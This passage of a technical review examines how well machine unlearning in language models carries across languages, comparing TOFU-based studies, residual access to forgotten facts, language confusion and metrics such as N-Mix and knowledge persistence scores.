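Their results don't rule out separate storage. In English, the attention modules, which move information between tokens, did most of the extraction. In most other languages, XGLM and EuroLLM relied more on feed-forward modules in the late layers. These modules might only turn a shared answer into a Russian or Turkish word, or they might also contribute part of the fact. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because it records only when a module's output points to the final answer.

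The choice of facts also favours a finding of sharing, because Fierro and colleagues only analysed facts that a model had completed correctly in the language concerned. EuroLLM completed 2,332 facts correctly in English, 308 in Korean and 42 in Japanese, and they left Japanese out. Facts that a model gives in English but not in Japanese might be stored quite differently. A correct completion can also be a good guess. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes rely on shortcuts, such as which words often occur together, and that these shortcuts involve different mechanisms from genuine recall.

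### Code, images and sound

Wu and colleagues extend the idea of a shared space beyond languages. Their semantic hub hypothesis holds that a model gives inputs with similar meanings similar vectors, whether they are sentences, code, images or sounds. Write $M(x)$ for a model's middle-layer vector for an input. If $a$ and $b$ have the same meaning in two formats, and $c$ is an unrelated input in the same format as $b$, they expect:

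$$\text{sim}(M(a), M(b)) > \text{sim}(M(a), M(c))$$

The comparison with $c$ matters because even unrelated inputs can have quite similar vectors. The inequality held on average for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. It also held for images and their captions in two vision-language models, and for sounds and their labels in an audio model. The test on code used the logit lens instead. After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers gave the English word "and" a higher probability than the next item in the list.

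They also tested whether the models use this shared space. In an image with two colours, they replaced the vectors for one colour with the vector for the name of a third. The model then named the third colour, and still named the unchanged one correctly, in more than 80% of cases at the best layer. Adding the difference between the English vectors for "good" and "bad" made Spanish and Chinese text more positive or negative.

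These experiments show that a picture can reach some of the same concepts as a word, though mostly simple ones like colours. Recognising red is much easier than recalling where a person in a photograph was born. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) tested factual recall in speech and found that spoken questions left weaker but detectable signs of the localised recall seen with text.

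### The capital of France, asked in German

The German question is "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist". The table divides the model's processing into four stages, based mainly on the results of Wendler, Fierro and their colleagues. The two right-hand columns are inferences about what would happen if an unlearning update trained only on English questions acted only at the given stage.

| Stage | What the model does with the German question | What the update would break | What it would leave |
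|---|---|---|---|
| Input, early layers | Combines the pieces of "Frankreich" into a representation of France | The step from the English name "France" to the country, and so other facts about France too | The German name and the stored capital |
| Concept, early and middle layers | Adds what it knows about France and works out that the question asks for a capital | The link between France and its capital, for every language that uses the same link | Any separate record in another language or a later layer |
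| Extraction, later layers | Selects the capital, to be given in German | The selection of an English answer | The link itself, and the selection of answers in other languages |
| Output, last layers | Gives "Paris" a high probability | "Paris" as the answer to this kind of question | Everything earlier, and probably the Russian spelling "Париж" |

"Paris" is spelled the same in English and German. An update that only made that word less likely could therefore also block the German answer, without changing any shared concept, and leave the Russian answer intact. Tests that use forgetting across languages to look for a shared store should have answers that are spelled differently in each language.

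Ordinary unlearning methods can change every stage at once. Xiang and colleagues found most of the change in the late layers, which suggests that the updates they studied acted mainly on extraction and output. MUTE is designed to act on the concept stage. An update there could do the most lasting damage to the fact, but only if the model stores the fact at that stage.

### Reasons to doubt a single store

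Verma and colleagues measured how much of an English edit at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B would reach other languages. For German, the share peaked at about 40% near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 8% at every layer, even the middle ones, where one would expect the most sharing.

This need not contradict the high similarity that Wu and colleagues found. Their measure compares whole vectors, while ROME's formula gives less weight to directions that are common in ordinary text. The shared part of a Hindi vector may lie mostly in those common directions, and the details that distinguish one fact from another may match less well. If so, a model could represent a question about France similarly in two languages but still retrieve the capital somewhat differently.

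Even within English, a model may store a fact in more than one place. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models organise stored facts at least partly by task format. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model worked out that the state was Texas and then that the capital was Austin, but it also used a direct shortcut. If two kinds of English question can use partly different records or paths, two languages could as well.

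Models may also learn many facts separately in each language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in each language it examined, models were better at recalling facts that appeared more often in the training text. In Russian, recall was nearly perfect for facts that appeared more than a thousand times. One would expect this if the model learned each fact from Russian text, but frequent practice could equally have taught it to express a shared fact in Russian. Also, facts that are common in Russian text are probably common in English too.

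### Why a shared question need not mean a single stored answer

A toy calculation shows why these two ideas can come apart. As with ROME, treat one weight matrix $W$ as a memory that turns the vector for a question into an answer. Let the English question be $s + e$ and the German one $s + g$, where $s$ is the part they share and $e$ and $g$ are specific to each language. All three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If $v$ is the vector that leads to "Paris", these two matrices both return $v$ for both questions:

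$$W_{\text{one}} = v\,s^\top, \qquad W_{\text{two}} = v\,e^\top + v\,g^\top$$

The first stores one association that both languages use, and the second stores a separate one for each language. Someone who looked only at the input and output vectors could not tell the two apart.

Now unlearn the fact in English. A training step on the English question changes the matrix along the direction of that question, so the change needed to cancel the English answer is:

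$$\Delta W = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,(s + e)^\top$$

This gives $-v$ when applied to the English question, removing the answer completely, and $-\tfrac{1}{2}v$ when applied to the German one, leaving half of it. The result is the same for both matrices because it depends only on how similar the two questions are.

Lizzo and Heck argue that when forgetting spreads to a language nobody targeted, the fact must be stored in a region that the languages share. The second matrix is a counterexample. A better test is to remove whatever the memory stores along $s$, which erases the fact from $W_{\text{one}}$ and leaves $W_{\text{two}}$ untouched. Their experiment with overlapping subspaces comes close to this test and favours a shared store. However, the part they removed could also have included what the model needs to understand questions about those authors, in which case the answers might have survived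 in separate records.

### What each explanation predicts

Activation patching could test the three explanations on TOFU's invented authors. Researchers would ask an unlearned model about a forgotten author in English and in German, then copy the middle-layer vector at the author's name into the original model, before unlearning. They would do the same with vectors from a model trained only on the retain set. If the original model answered correctly more often with the unlearned model's vectors than with the retain-only model's, the unlearned model's vectors must still contain some information about the fact.

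Under the first explanation, the vectors from both languages should pass this test after unlearning in English. Under the second, the German vector should do clearly better than the English one, at least if the model had learned the facts in both languages. Under the third, neither vector should pass if the developer changed the right shared stage, though both might after an ordinary update.

The test could fail if the model stores the answer in layers after the patch. Those layers might supply the author's birthplace even when the vector came from the retain-only model. The researchers would then have to repeat the test at later layers, where the vectors depend more on the output language.

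The experiments on ordinary models can't replace this test, because they mostly used everyday words, opposites and facts that the models already got right. Developers are more likely to want to remove facts about little-known people, which may appear in a model's training data in only one language. Even for well-known facts, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* notes that the question of whether models store them in shared or language-specific parameters "remains largely unanswered".

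## How much of a forgotten fact comes back in other languages

Skow and colleagues ran the widest survey of leakage between languages so far. It covers 174 language-script pairs in 18 scripts, and 101 of the pairs have little text for a model to learn from. Most other studies test five to ten languages, usually ones with plenty of text.

### Facts learned in one language

Skow and colleagues taught three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) about TOFU's invented authors in 27 languages, using a fresh copy for each language. They then applied three unlearning methods separately to each of the 81 resulting models, to make it forget 20 of the authors in the language it had been taught in. Another 44 runs on models taught in three languages brought the total to 287 unlearned models.

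A method can seem to spread forgetting to other languages well only because it ran for longer. To prevent this, the comparison uses the first checkpoint at which the model had lost at least 95% of the probability added by teaching, measured in the language used for unlearning. The table shows the results, in per cent, for models taught in one language. Removal is $1 - R$, so 100% means that the model does no better than a retain-only model.

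| Method | Removal in the taught language | Removal with only the question in another language | Removal with question and answer in another language | Other languages at least 90% forgotten | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

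Gradient difference has the highest removal, at 110.5%, but a figure above 100% is a sign of damage. It means the unlearned model gives the correct answer less probability than the retain-only model, which never saw the fact. As an invented example, suppose the retain-only model gives an answer in Swahili a probability of 0.20, teaching raises it to 0.30, and unlearning lowers it to 0.19. Removal is then $(0.30 - 0.19)/(0.30 - 0.20) = 110\%$. The drop from 0.20 to 0.19 can't be lost knowledge about the author, because the retain-only model has none. The unlearned model has either become worse at writing plausible Swahili or learned to avoid these particular answers.

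Unlearning can easily overshoot on these routes because teaching had added so little probability there (0.09 on average). The 71.1% also counts every language that passed 100%, so some of the apparent successes are probably due to damage. The fact also survived in some languages, which isn't visible in the average. The worst language typically kept about a quarter of the original gap.

RMU left the largest share of the gap, 36% on average, when both question and answer changed language. The gap was small to begin with, so this is only a few hundredths in probability. The results for the worst languages are more worrying, although each figure in the last column is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of dozens of measurements.

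The worst language also varies a lot. With SimNPO, no language was the worst for more than 5 of the 70 models in this comparison, and the most frequent included Kannada, Galician and Kamba. With RMU, though, Russian was the worst for 27 of the 70. So a developer can't check a few likely languages and assume the rest are safe.

A smaller test seems to show almost no leakage. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU's fictional authors, then used four methods, separately, to make it forget two of them. They translated the 40 questions about those two into seven languages. Of 1,116 answers, only 33 (2.95%) overlapped enough with the correct answer to count as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

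The model could probably give few correct answers in those languages even before unlearning. Skow and colleagues taught the same base model in English, which raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of only 0.04 across the other 173 language-script pairs. German, Spanish and French were among the ten languages where that model gained most from teaching, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were not. The leaks that Gupta and colleagues found follow the same pattern.

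The four methods also gave the same rate in every language except French, where one method differed by a single answer. The rates would probably vary more if the leaks were facts that each method had failed to remove. Answers that happen to share a few words with the correct one could produce such similar rates.

Gupta and colleagues found far more leakage with adversarial prompts in English, which recovered some information in 73% to 84% of attempts, though they measured leakage differently. For a model that learned its facts only in English, these prompts may well be a bigger risk than plain translations.

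### Facts learned in several languages

Much more survives when the model has learned the facts in several languages. Skow and colleagues taught the same three models the facts in six languages at once, trying three different sets of languages, and then used SimNPO to unlearn the facts in only one of the six. The models kept an average of 72% to 88% of their access in the other five languages across the nine combinations of model and language set, with a mean of 82%. In the models taught in one language, SimNPO left 18%.

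The settings of the two experiments differ slightly, and the six-language figures come from a single training run for each choice of language, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Even the worst language in the first experiment kept only 49%, well below the average across languages in the second. After the model unlearned in English alone, a judge model rated 55% of its generated answers about forgotten authors as giving away everything in the correct answer.

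Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, taught a larger model, Aya-Expanse 8B, about TOFU's authors in ten languages, then had it forget two authors in one language at a time. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct English answers an average probability of 0.98, compared with 0.09 for a retain-only model. Unlearning with gradient difference lowered the model's probability to 0.00 when done in English, but only to 0.32 when done in French and 0.78 in Hindi.

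The next table converts their results for unlearning in English to residual access. The middle column adds the KL penalty against drift.

| Asked and answered in | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Indonesian | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Korean | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
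| Japanese | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Hebrew | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Farsi | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Hindi | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting stays mostly in the language where it was applied. That fits NPO, which left an average of 84% in the other nine languages, but is less accurate for gradient difference, which left 49%, and the version with KL, which left 39%.

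The methods differ partly because their runs stopped at different stages of forgetting. With NPO, forgetting was still incomplete even in English, while the other two methods had overshot. Skow and colleagues' stopping rule is designed to avoid this mismatch. The ranking of languages varies less across methods than the amount of knowledge that comes back. When Farashah and colleagues compared the methods across all pairs of languages, the patterns correlated at 0.77 to 0.92.

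### Stereotypes spread further than facts

Farashah and colleagues also tried to make the same model unlearn national stereotypes. They used SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes about people from 178 countries, and turned it into multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model reads that a person is wealthy and has to choose where the person is from, with "Unknown" among the options. They trained the model to choose "Unknown" over the stereotyped answer, then tested it in all ten languages.

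After training in English alone, the model chose fewer stereotyped answers and more "Unknown" answers in every language. NPO gave similar results. Farashah and colleagues attribute this to the languages sharing representations, which would fit either the first or the third explanation.

A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned one habit, picking "Unknown" whenever a question asks where someone is from, rather than forgetting thousands of separate facts. The habit works for any question of that form, whereas forgetting an author's birthplace in Hindi requires changing one particular answer. One could test this by asking similar questions that do have an answer, such as where a person is from after the prompt has stated it.

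Some of the spread may also be damage to the model. The share of "Unknown" answers rose most consistently in Japanese, whichever language the researchers used for unlearning, but the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary Japanese text. The model also started out more biased in some languages than in others, so drops of the same size aren't directly comparable.

### When damage looks like forgetting

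Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, used real events that happened after the release of Llama-3.1-8B, the model they tested. They paired each fact to forget with a similar fact to keep, so a fact about Hurricane Helene could be paired with the same type of fact about Hurricane Milton. They taught the model both sets in ten languages, then trained it to unlearn the first set in one language at a time.

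The table gives average scores for overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. "Same language" is the one used for unlearning.

| Model | Facts to forget, same language | Facts to forget, other languages | Facts to keep, same language | Facts to keep, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Retain-only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
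| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Shao and colleagues say that forgetting carries over only partly to other languages, because the scores in the second column are higher than those in the first. But every method's score in the second column is below 0.21, the score of the retain-only model, which never learned the facts. By that standard, the methods removed too much in other languages, at least on average.

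The last column suggests why. NPO and SimNPO preserved the paired facts in the language used for unlearning, but the score for them fell by nearly half in the other nine. The training examples of facts to keep were all in the unlearning language, so nothing protected the same facts in the others. Accuracy also fell on Belebele, a reading comprehension test in all ten languages, from 81% to 57% with NPO and to 61% with SimNPO.

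If the model also loses the paired facts it was meant to keep, forgetting in other languages is weak evidence of a shared store of facts. A better measure would subtract the loss on facts to keep from the loss on facts to forget, separately in each language. With SimNPO, scores in other languages fell by 0.60 on facts to forget and by 0.33 on facts to keep. So some of the forgetting across languages was selective, but over half of the 0.60 drop may be general damage.

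The averages also hide pairs of languages where the facts clearly survived. After unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference, the score in English was still 0.52, far above what a model without the facts would get. The Bengali score was only 0.009 when the same method was applied in English. For some pairs, translating a question was much more effective than rewording it. When Shao and colleagues used wordings that the model had not seen in training, average scores for the facts to forget changed by less than four percentage points across all the methods.

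### Whether direction matters

The gap between Bengali and English is too large to dismiss, and Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting is directional. A developer who knows that unlearning in English also works in Bengali can't assume that unlearning in Bengali works in English.

The evidence from Farashah and colleagues is weaker than they suggest. In their main example, which used gradient difference with KL, unlearning in English left 38% of the original probability in Russian, while unlearning in Russian left only 20% in English. But their full results show a probability of 0.45 in both directions with plain gradient difference, and residual access of 0.83 in both directions with NPO. The Russian run with KL also did unusual damage to retained facts, lowering their probability in Russian from 0.93 to 0.53, while the English run lowered it in English only from 0.98 to 0.76.

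They also say that unlearning in Farsi strongly affects Arabic, but that unlearning in Arabic affects Farsi only marginally. Yet in the same run, unlearning in Arabic cut the probability of the Farsi answers from 0.91 to 0.41. That is a substantial effect, though smaller than the effect of Farsi on Arabic (0.91 to 0.28). For some pairs of languages, the effect does seem to be stronger in one direction, but one should check that the difference also appears with another method before drawing conclusions about how the languages are related.

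### Forgetting in one language only

Developers usually want a model to forget a fact in every language. Shao and colleagues also tested whether a model could forget a fact in one language and still give it in the other nine. This was mainly a stress test of whether anyone can control how far forgetting spreads, and they don't claim that success would mean the fact was no longer in the model.

None of the six methods tested could limit unlearning to chosen languages. In the languages where the model was supposed to keep the facts, it scored 0.81 before unlearning and 0.18 after unlearning with the best method. Unlearning also damaged related facts that the model was supposed to keep in every language. When NPO was applied in Arabic, the score on these facts was 0.60 in Arabic but averaged 0.03 in the other languages.

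This damage may not show up on a general exam. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the Belebele exam only from 81% to 79%, but the score in other languages for facts the model was supposed to keep fell from 0.80 to 0.16.

These results make it unlikely that each language has a fully separate copy of a fact, because removing one copy should then leave the other nine intact. But they don't show that the languages share a copy, since a destructive update could damage ten separate copies as easily as one shared copy.

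### Script, family, grammar and the amount of text

Researchers have proposed several features of a language that might predict leakage. None of them works well across the studies.

The clearest evidence that **script** matters comes from Lizzo and Heck. With their method UNLEARN, forgetting carried over between English, Spanish and Italian in all six directions, passing TOFU's test in both Llama 3 and Aya 23. Forgetting from any of these languages failed the test for Hindi in its native script in Llama 3 and for Chinese characters in Aya 23. But script may not be the reason, because English, Spanish and Italian also belong to the same language family and have similar grammar. When Hindi was written in Latin letters, forgetting carried over to it from English in Llama 3, but not from Italian, where the p-value of 0.014 was too low to pass.

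Damage may also explain some of these failures, because after unlearning in Italian, Llama 3's utility in native-script Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.22.

Skow and colleagues' models taught in six languages provide a fairer comparison. One set of languages all used Latin letters (English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish and Vietnamese), while another mixed five scripts. Forgetting spread only slightly better in the Latin-letter set, so script is probably not the main barrier. Average residual access was 0.72 in the Latin-letter set and 0.79 in the mixed set for Tiny Aya, 0.78 and 0.82 for Qwen, and 0.85 and 0.86 for Llama.

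In Farashah and colleagues' results, language family is a poor predictor of how far unlearning spreads. Russian, Farsi and Hindi are related to English, yet they kept 45% to 82% of the original gap after unlearning in English with gradient difference. Korean and Indonesian, which are unrelated to English, kept less than a quarter.

**Grammar** was the best of the three predictors of leakage that Farashah and colleagues tested. They took the distances between languages from a database of the world's languages. Grammatical distance had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 with leakage, depending on the method, so it accounts for only 12% to 16% of the variation. As expected, forgetting spread well between Japanese and Korean, which have similar grammar, but it also spread well in both directions between English and Korean, which have very different grammar.

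The other two predictors were overall phonological distance, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.17, and "inventory" distance, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.30. Inventory distance compares which speech sounds two languages use. A text model isn't trained on sounds, so this correlation probably reflects something else that related or neighbouring languages share, such as names and loanwords. The correlation with grammar could have the same explanation. Farashah and colleagues didn't test script or shared vocabulary as alternative explanations.

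**The amount of training text** in a language may also affect how well unlearning spreads from it, and Farashah and colleagues cite earlier work by Lu and Koehn that treats it as the main factor. Unlearning in English does tend to spread well. It left the facts least accessible in the other languages in eight of Skow and colleagues' nine combinations of model and language set, and it spread best in Farashah and colleagues' runs with plain gradient difference. But unlearning in Indonesian spread better when they added the KL penalty, and unlearning in Arabic or Japanese spread poorly even though both languages have plenty of text. Japanese was the worst language to unlearn in for all three of Skow and colleagues' models in the mixed-script set, yet it was one of the two best for Shao and colleagues with gradient ascent.

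The amount of text in a language is also a poor predictor of whether a fact will survive there. Most of the languages that Skow and colleagues found hardest for unlearning to reach have little text, but Russian and Chinese, which have a lot, were also among the hardest.

Skow and colleagues found a much stronger pattern, in which the languages that gained the most from teaching also lost the most during unlearning. When only the question was in another language, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. When both the question and the answer were, it ranged from 0.35 with RMU in Llama to 0.90 with gradient difference in Tiny Aya. But the probability before unlearning is part of both the gain and the loss, so the two would correlate even if unlearning removed the same share in every language. As Skow and colleagues note, the result doesn't show that the models forgot more completely in the languages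 that gained the most.

Without a good way to predict which languages will bring a fact back, testing a few can't establish that the fact is unrecoverable. Lizzo and Heck make the same argument about privacy and propose three levels of testing: the original questions, then changes that keep the meaning (such as translation), then deliberate attacks.

Lizzo and Heck argue that a fixed test supports only the claim that the model passes that test, even though a developer might consider it good enough in practice because testing every language is too expensive. This seems right, but with 174 language-script pairs even the second level takes a lot of work, and passing it would still not show whether the model resists attacks.

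### Whether teaching explains the disagreements

The studies disagree about how much knowledge leaks and what predicts it. The table compares average residual access in languages not used for unlearning. Shao and colleagues' figures use overlap scores instead of probabilities, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Experiment | Languages used for teaching | Share of taught facts to forget | Method | Access left in other languages |
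|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skow and colleagues | 1 | 10% | SimNPO | 18% |
| Skow and colleagues | 1 | 10% | Gradient difference | −11% |
| Skow and colleagues | 6 | 10% | SimNPO | 82% |
| Farashah and colleagues (in English) | 10 | 1% | Gradient difference | 49% |
| Farashah and colleagues (in English) | 10 | 1% | NPO | 84% |
| Shao and colleagues | 10 | 50% | Gradient difference | −12% |
| Shao and colleagues | 10 | 50% | SimNPO | −8% |

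The number of languages used for teaching explains a good part of this. Much more survived in Skow and Farashah's multilingual models than in the models taught in one language, with either SimNPO or gradient difference. Similarly, the model that Xiang and colleagues taught in five languages still scored 92 in Chinese after unlearning in English.

As with that Chinese score, the model could have separate records of the fact in each language, or the block could fail to cover languages other than English. Teaching in Hindi trains the model to turn a Hindi question into a Hindi answer, and it may do this well enough to get around a block on English. The measurements don't distinguish between these explanations, because under either one, more teaching in Hindi would leave more access in Hindi.

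The size of the forget set might explain why Shao and colleagues found so little left. The languages used in teaching don't explain it, since their model also learned the facts in ten languages. They asked the model to forget as many facts as it kept, while Farashah and colleagues removed two authors out of 200. Shao and colleagues also let the methods run well past the level of a retain-only model. A larger and longer update is more likely to damage every language, and the scores for facts to keep suggest that this happened.

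Hwang and colleagues, who have also studied whether facts disappear consistently across pairs of languages, have released another benchmark, μ²-bench. But a new benchmark won't settle the question if it changes the facts, the model and the stopping point all at once. A more useful experiment would train the same model on the same facts in either one language or ten, and keep the forget set, unlearning method and stopping rule fixed. Skow and colleagues already have most of the models needed for this.

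The answer would matter for facts from pretraining, which may appear in one language or many. A private person in Hungary may appear only in Hungarian text, so the 18% that SimNPO left in models taught in one language is probably the better estimate. The basics of virology appear in every major language, so the 82% left in models taught in six languages seems closer. If so, unlearning in one language would work worst for the hazardous knowledge that developers most want to remove.

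## When an answer in another language counts as leakage

How much leakage a study finds depends on how the researchers decide whether an answer reveals the fact. If they match words, they can miss a correct answer in an unexpected language. They can also count a lucky guess as a remembered fact, or mistake a broken model for one that has forgotten.

### Correct answers that score zero

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, invented 40 people and wrote seven questions about each, on details such as birthday, job and religion. They trained Qwen2-7B on the answers in five languages until it reproduced them almost perfectly, then had it unlearn a few of the people in English only.

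The table shows results for gradient difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Overlap" compares the words of the answer with the correct answer in the language of the question. "Meaning" uses ChatGPT to check whether the answer contains the same information, in any language.

| Question in | Facts to forget, overlap | Facts to forget, meaning | Facts to keep, overlap | Facts to keep, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
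| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The model replied in Chinese to nearly every question asked in four languages, and many of the answers were correct. Overlap scores made it look as if the model had forgotten everything in those languages, including the facts it was meant to keep. Answering a question in a different language from the one it was asked in is called language confusion.

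Hwang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent makes certain English words less likely, and that a multilingual model can meet that objective by writing the same thing in another language. Llama-2, a mainly English model, rarely switched languages. Llama-3.1, which they taught in a different set of five languages, answered English questions in Spanish. Qwen2 didn't switch when it had learned the facts only in English, or when the unlearning covered all five languages.

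This explanation is incomplete, because German questions also got Chinese answers, although the unlearning data contained no German. With gradient difference, the model was still trained on English answers about the people it was supposed to retain knowledge of, yet it answered questions about them in Chinese. It seems to have learned a general tendency to write in Chinese.

### How N-Mix detects a switch of language

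To measure language confusion, Hwang and colleagues cut each answer into overlapping fragments of length $n$ and run a language detector on each one:

$$\text{N-Mix}_n = 100 \times \frac{\text{fragments not in the language of the question}}{\text{all fragments of length } n}$$

The final score averages the results for fragment lengths of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The method uses fragments because detectors are unreliable on short or mixed sentences.

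Suppose an English question gets the answer "Her hobby is la pesca deportiva" (sport fishing). The answer has four three-word fragments. A detector would probably class "Her hobby is" and "hobby is la" as English, and "is la pesca" and "la pesca deportiva" as Spanish, so N-Mix for this length would be 50. An answer entirely in Spanish would score 100.

After unlearning in English, Qwen2 scored 100 on questions in English, German and Russian, 96 in Korean and 0 in Chinese. Llama-2 stayed below 1 in all five languages. A high score is a warning that word overlap can't be trusted, but it isn't evidence that the model remembers anything, because Chinese nonsense would also score 100.

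### Judging meaning, and what it still gets wrong

Word overlap can also overstate what a model knows. On TOFU, Xiang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.44 for overlap and Gemma2-9B scored 0.37 before any training on the invented authors. When the researchers used GPT-5 to judge meaning instead, it agreed with human annotators on 94% to 96% of a sample in three languages, far more often than overlap did.

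Comparing answers by vector similarity has a related problem. Shao and colleagues found that the correct answer for a fact to forget had a similarity of about 0.5 to the correct answer for its paired fact to keep. So a similarity of 0.5 after unlearning may mean only that the model gave a plausible wrong answer, such as the damage from a different hurricane.

A judge that grades by meaning avoids these errors, but it still counts a correct guess as a correct answer. In Hwang and colleagues' data, gender has two possible values, religion and education have three each, and residence has ten. Guessing at random from the lists of possible values would get about 20% of the questions right. The judged scores of 0.36 to 0.64 are higher, but all are multiples of one fourteenth, so each probably comes from just 14 questions. The Russian score would then be five correct answers out of 14, which could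 be luck. Testing a retain-only model would have shown how many correct guesses to expect, but Hwang and colleagues compared the scores only with scores on the facts the model was meant to keep.

### Facts that survive in only some languages

Even with perfect judging, an average for each language can understate how many facts a user could recover. Suppose that, after an attempt to remove five facts from each of two models, A and B, each model answers exactly one of the five correctly in English, one in Russian and one in Tamil. Both score 20% in every language. But model A gets the same fact right each time, while model B gets a different one right in each language, so a user who tries all three languages can recover three facts from model B.

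Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, propose two scores that follow each fact across languages. The **Knowledge Persistence Score** starts from the facts a model has forgotten in one language $l_1$ and asks how many it still gives in another language $l_2$:

$$\text{ps}(l_1, l_2) = \frac{\text{facts forgotten in } l_1 \text{ but answered correctly in } l_2}{\text{facts forgotten in } l_1}$$

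The score is the average of this fraction over all the comparison languages, and lower is better. In the example, each model has forgotten four facts in English. Model A gives none of the four in Russian or Tamil, so it scores 0. Model B gives one of them in Russian and another in Tamil, so it scores $(1/4 + 1/4)/2 = 0.25$.

The **Knowledge Separability Score** also uses the facts to keep. It first gives every fact $i$ a forgetting score, where $\text{SE}_{i,l}$ is 1 if the answer in language $l$ has the right meaning and 0 otherwise:

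$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \text{SE}_{i,l}$$

A second version of $S_i$ replaces SE with the probability of the correct answer. The main form of the separability score, KSS-ROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen fact to forget has a higher $S_i$ than a randomly chosen fact to keep, with ties counting as half. It is 1 when every fact to forget has a higher $S_i$ than every fact to keep, and 0.5 when the two groups are indistinguishable.

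Suppose both models also have four facts to keep and answer all of them correctly in every language, so these facts all have $S_i = 0$. This gives 20 pairs of a fact to forget and a fact to keep. In model A, the surviving fact also has $S_i = 0$ and ties with all four facts to keep, so the score is $(16 + 2)/20 = 0.90$. In model B, the three surviving facts have $S_i = 2/3$ and the other two have $S_i = 1$, so every fact to forget has a higher $S_i$ than every fact to keep, and the score is 1.00.

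Model B therefore gets a perfect separability score, although it leaks three facts and model A leaks only one. Model A gets a perfect persistence score, although one of its facts is available in every language. A simpler measure would be the share of facts that a model gives in at least one language, which is 20% for model A and 60% for model B. That measure needs a retain-only model for comparison, though, because the chance of a correct guess rises with the number of languages tested. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a fact in each of ten languages, and the guesses are independent, it has a 40% chance of getting the fact right in at least one.

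### Results in languages left out of the training

Hwang and colleagues applied both scores to Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 19 questions about each of 200 invented people, taught the model the answers in eight languages, and then had it unlearn the answers about some of the people in all eight. They left Afrikaans and Spanish out of both steps. The table gives the probability version of KSS-ROC after the model unlearned 1% of the facts.

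| Method | Eight training languages | Afrikaans and Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Gradient difference | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Pruning | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Every method separated the facts less well in Afrikaans and Spanish, the two languages not used in training. Scores in those languages dropped to between 0.51 and 0.63 when the methods had to remove 5% of the facts.

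A low score in Afrikaans doesn't necessarily mean that the facts survived there. If the model had never been able to give most of these facts in Afrikaans, the facts to keep would look as forgotten as the facts to forget, and no method could separate the two. The persistence score is more direct evidence of survival. Of the facts the model had forgotten in one training language after unlearning 1% of the facts with NPO, it still gave an average of 10% when asked in Afrikaans or Spanish, and 15% when asked in another training language. After unlearning 5%, these figures were 15% and 31%. Some of the answers could be guesses, since the score doesn't subtract what a retain-only model would get right.

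Persistence was lowest when the researchers started from English. Of the facts that the model no longer gave in English, it gave only 5% in Afrikaans or Spanish. This is probably because the model answers best in English, so it can rarely give a fact in another language if it can't give it in English.

Hwang and colleagues also report a stricter form of the separability score, based on precision and recall, which penalises a method for making the model forget facts it should keep. In the training languages, with 1% of the data to forget, NPO scored 0.88 and pruning only 0.12, though their KSS-ROC scores were close. Pruning, which removes parts of the network, also removed many facts the model should have kept.

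The two held-out languages are an easy test, because both use the Latin alphabet and belong to the same language family as English. The group's later benchmark, *μ²-Bench* (2026), also tests held-out languages. In those languages, LingTea, a method designed for multilingual unlearning, beats its rivals in 72 of 84 comparisons, compared with 58 of 84 in the training languages. These rankings show which method did best but don't establish whether any of them removed the facts.

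### Models that only look as if they had forgotten

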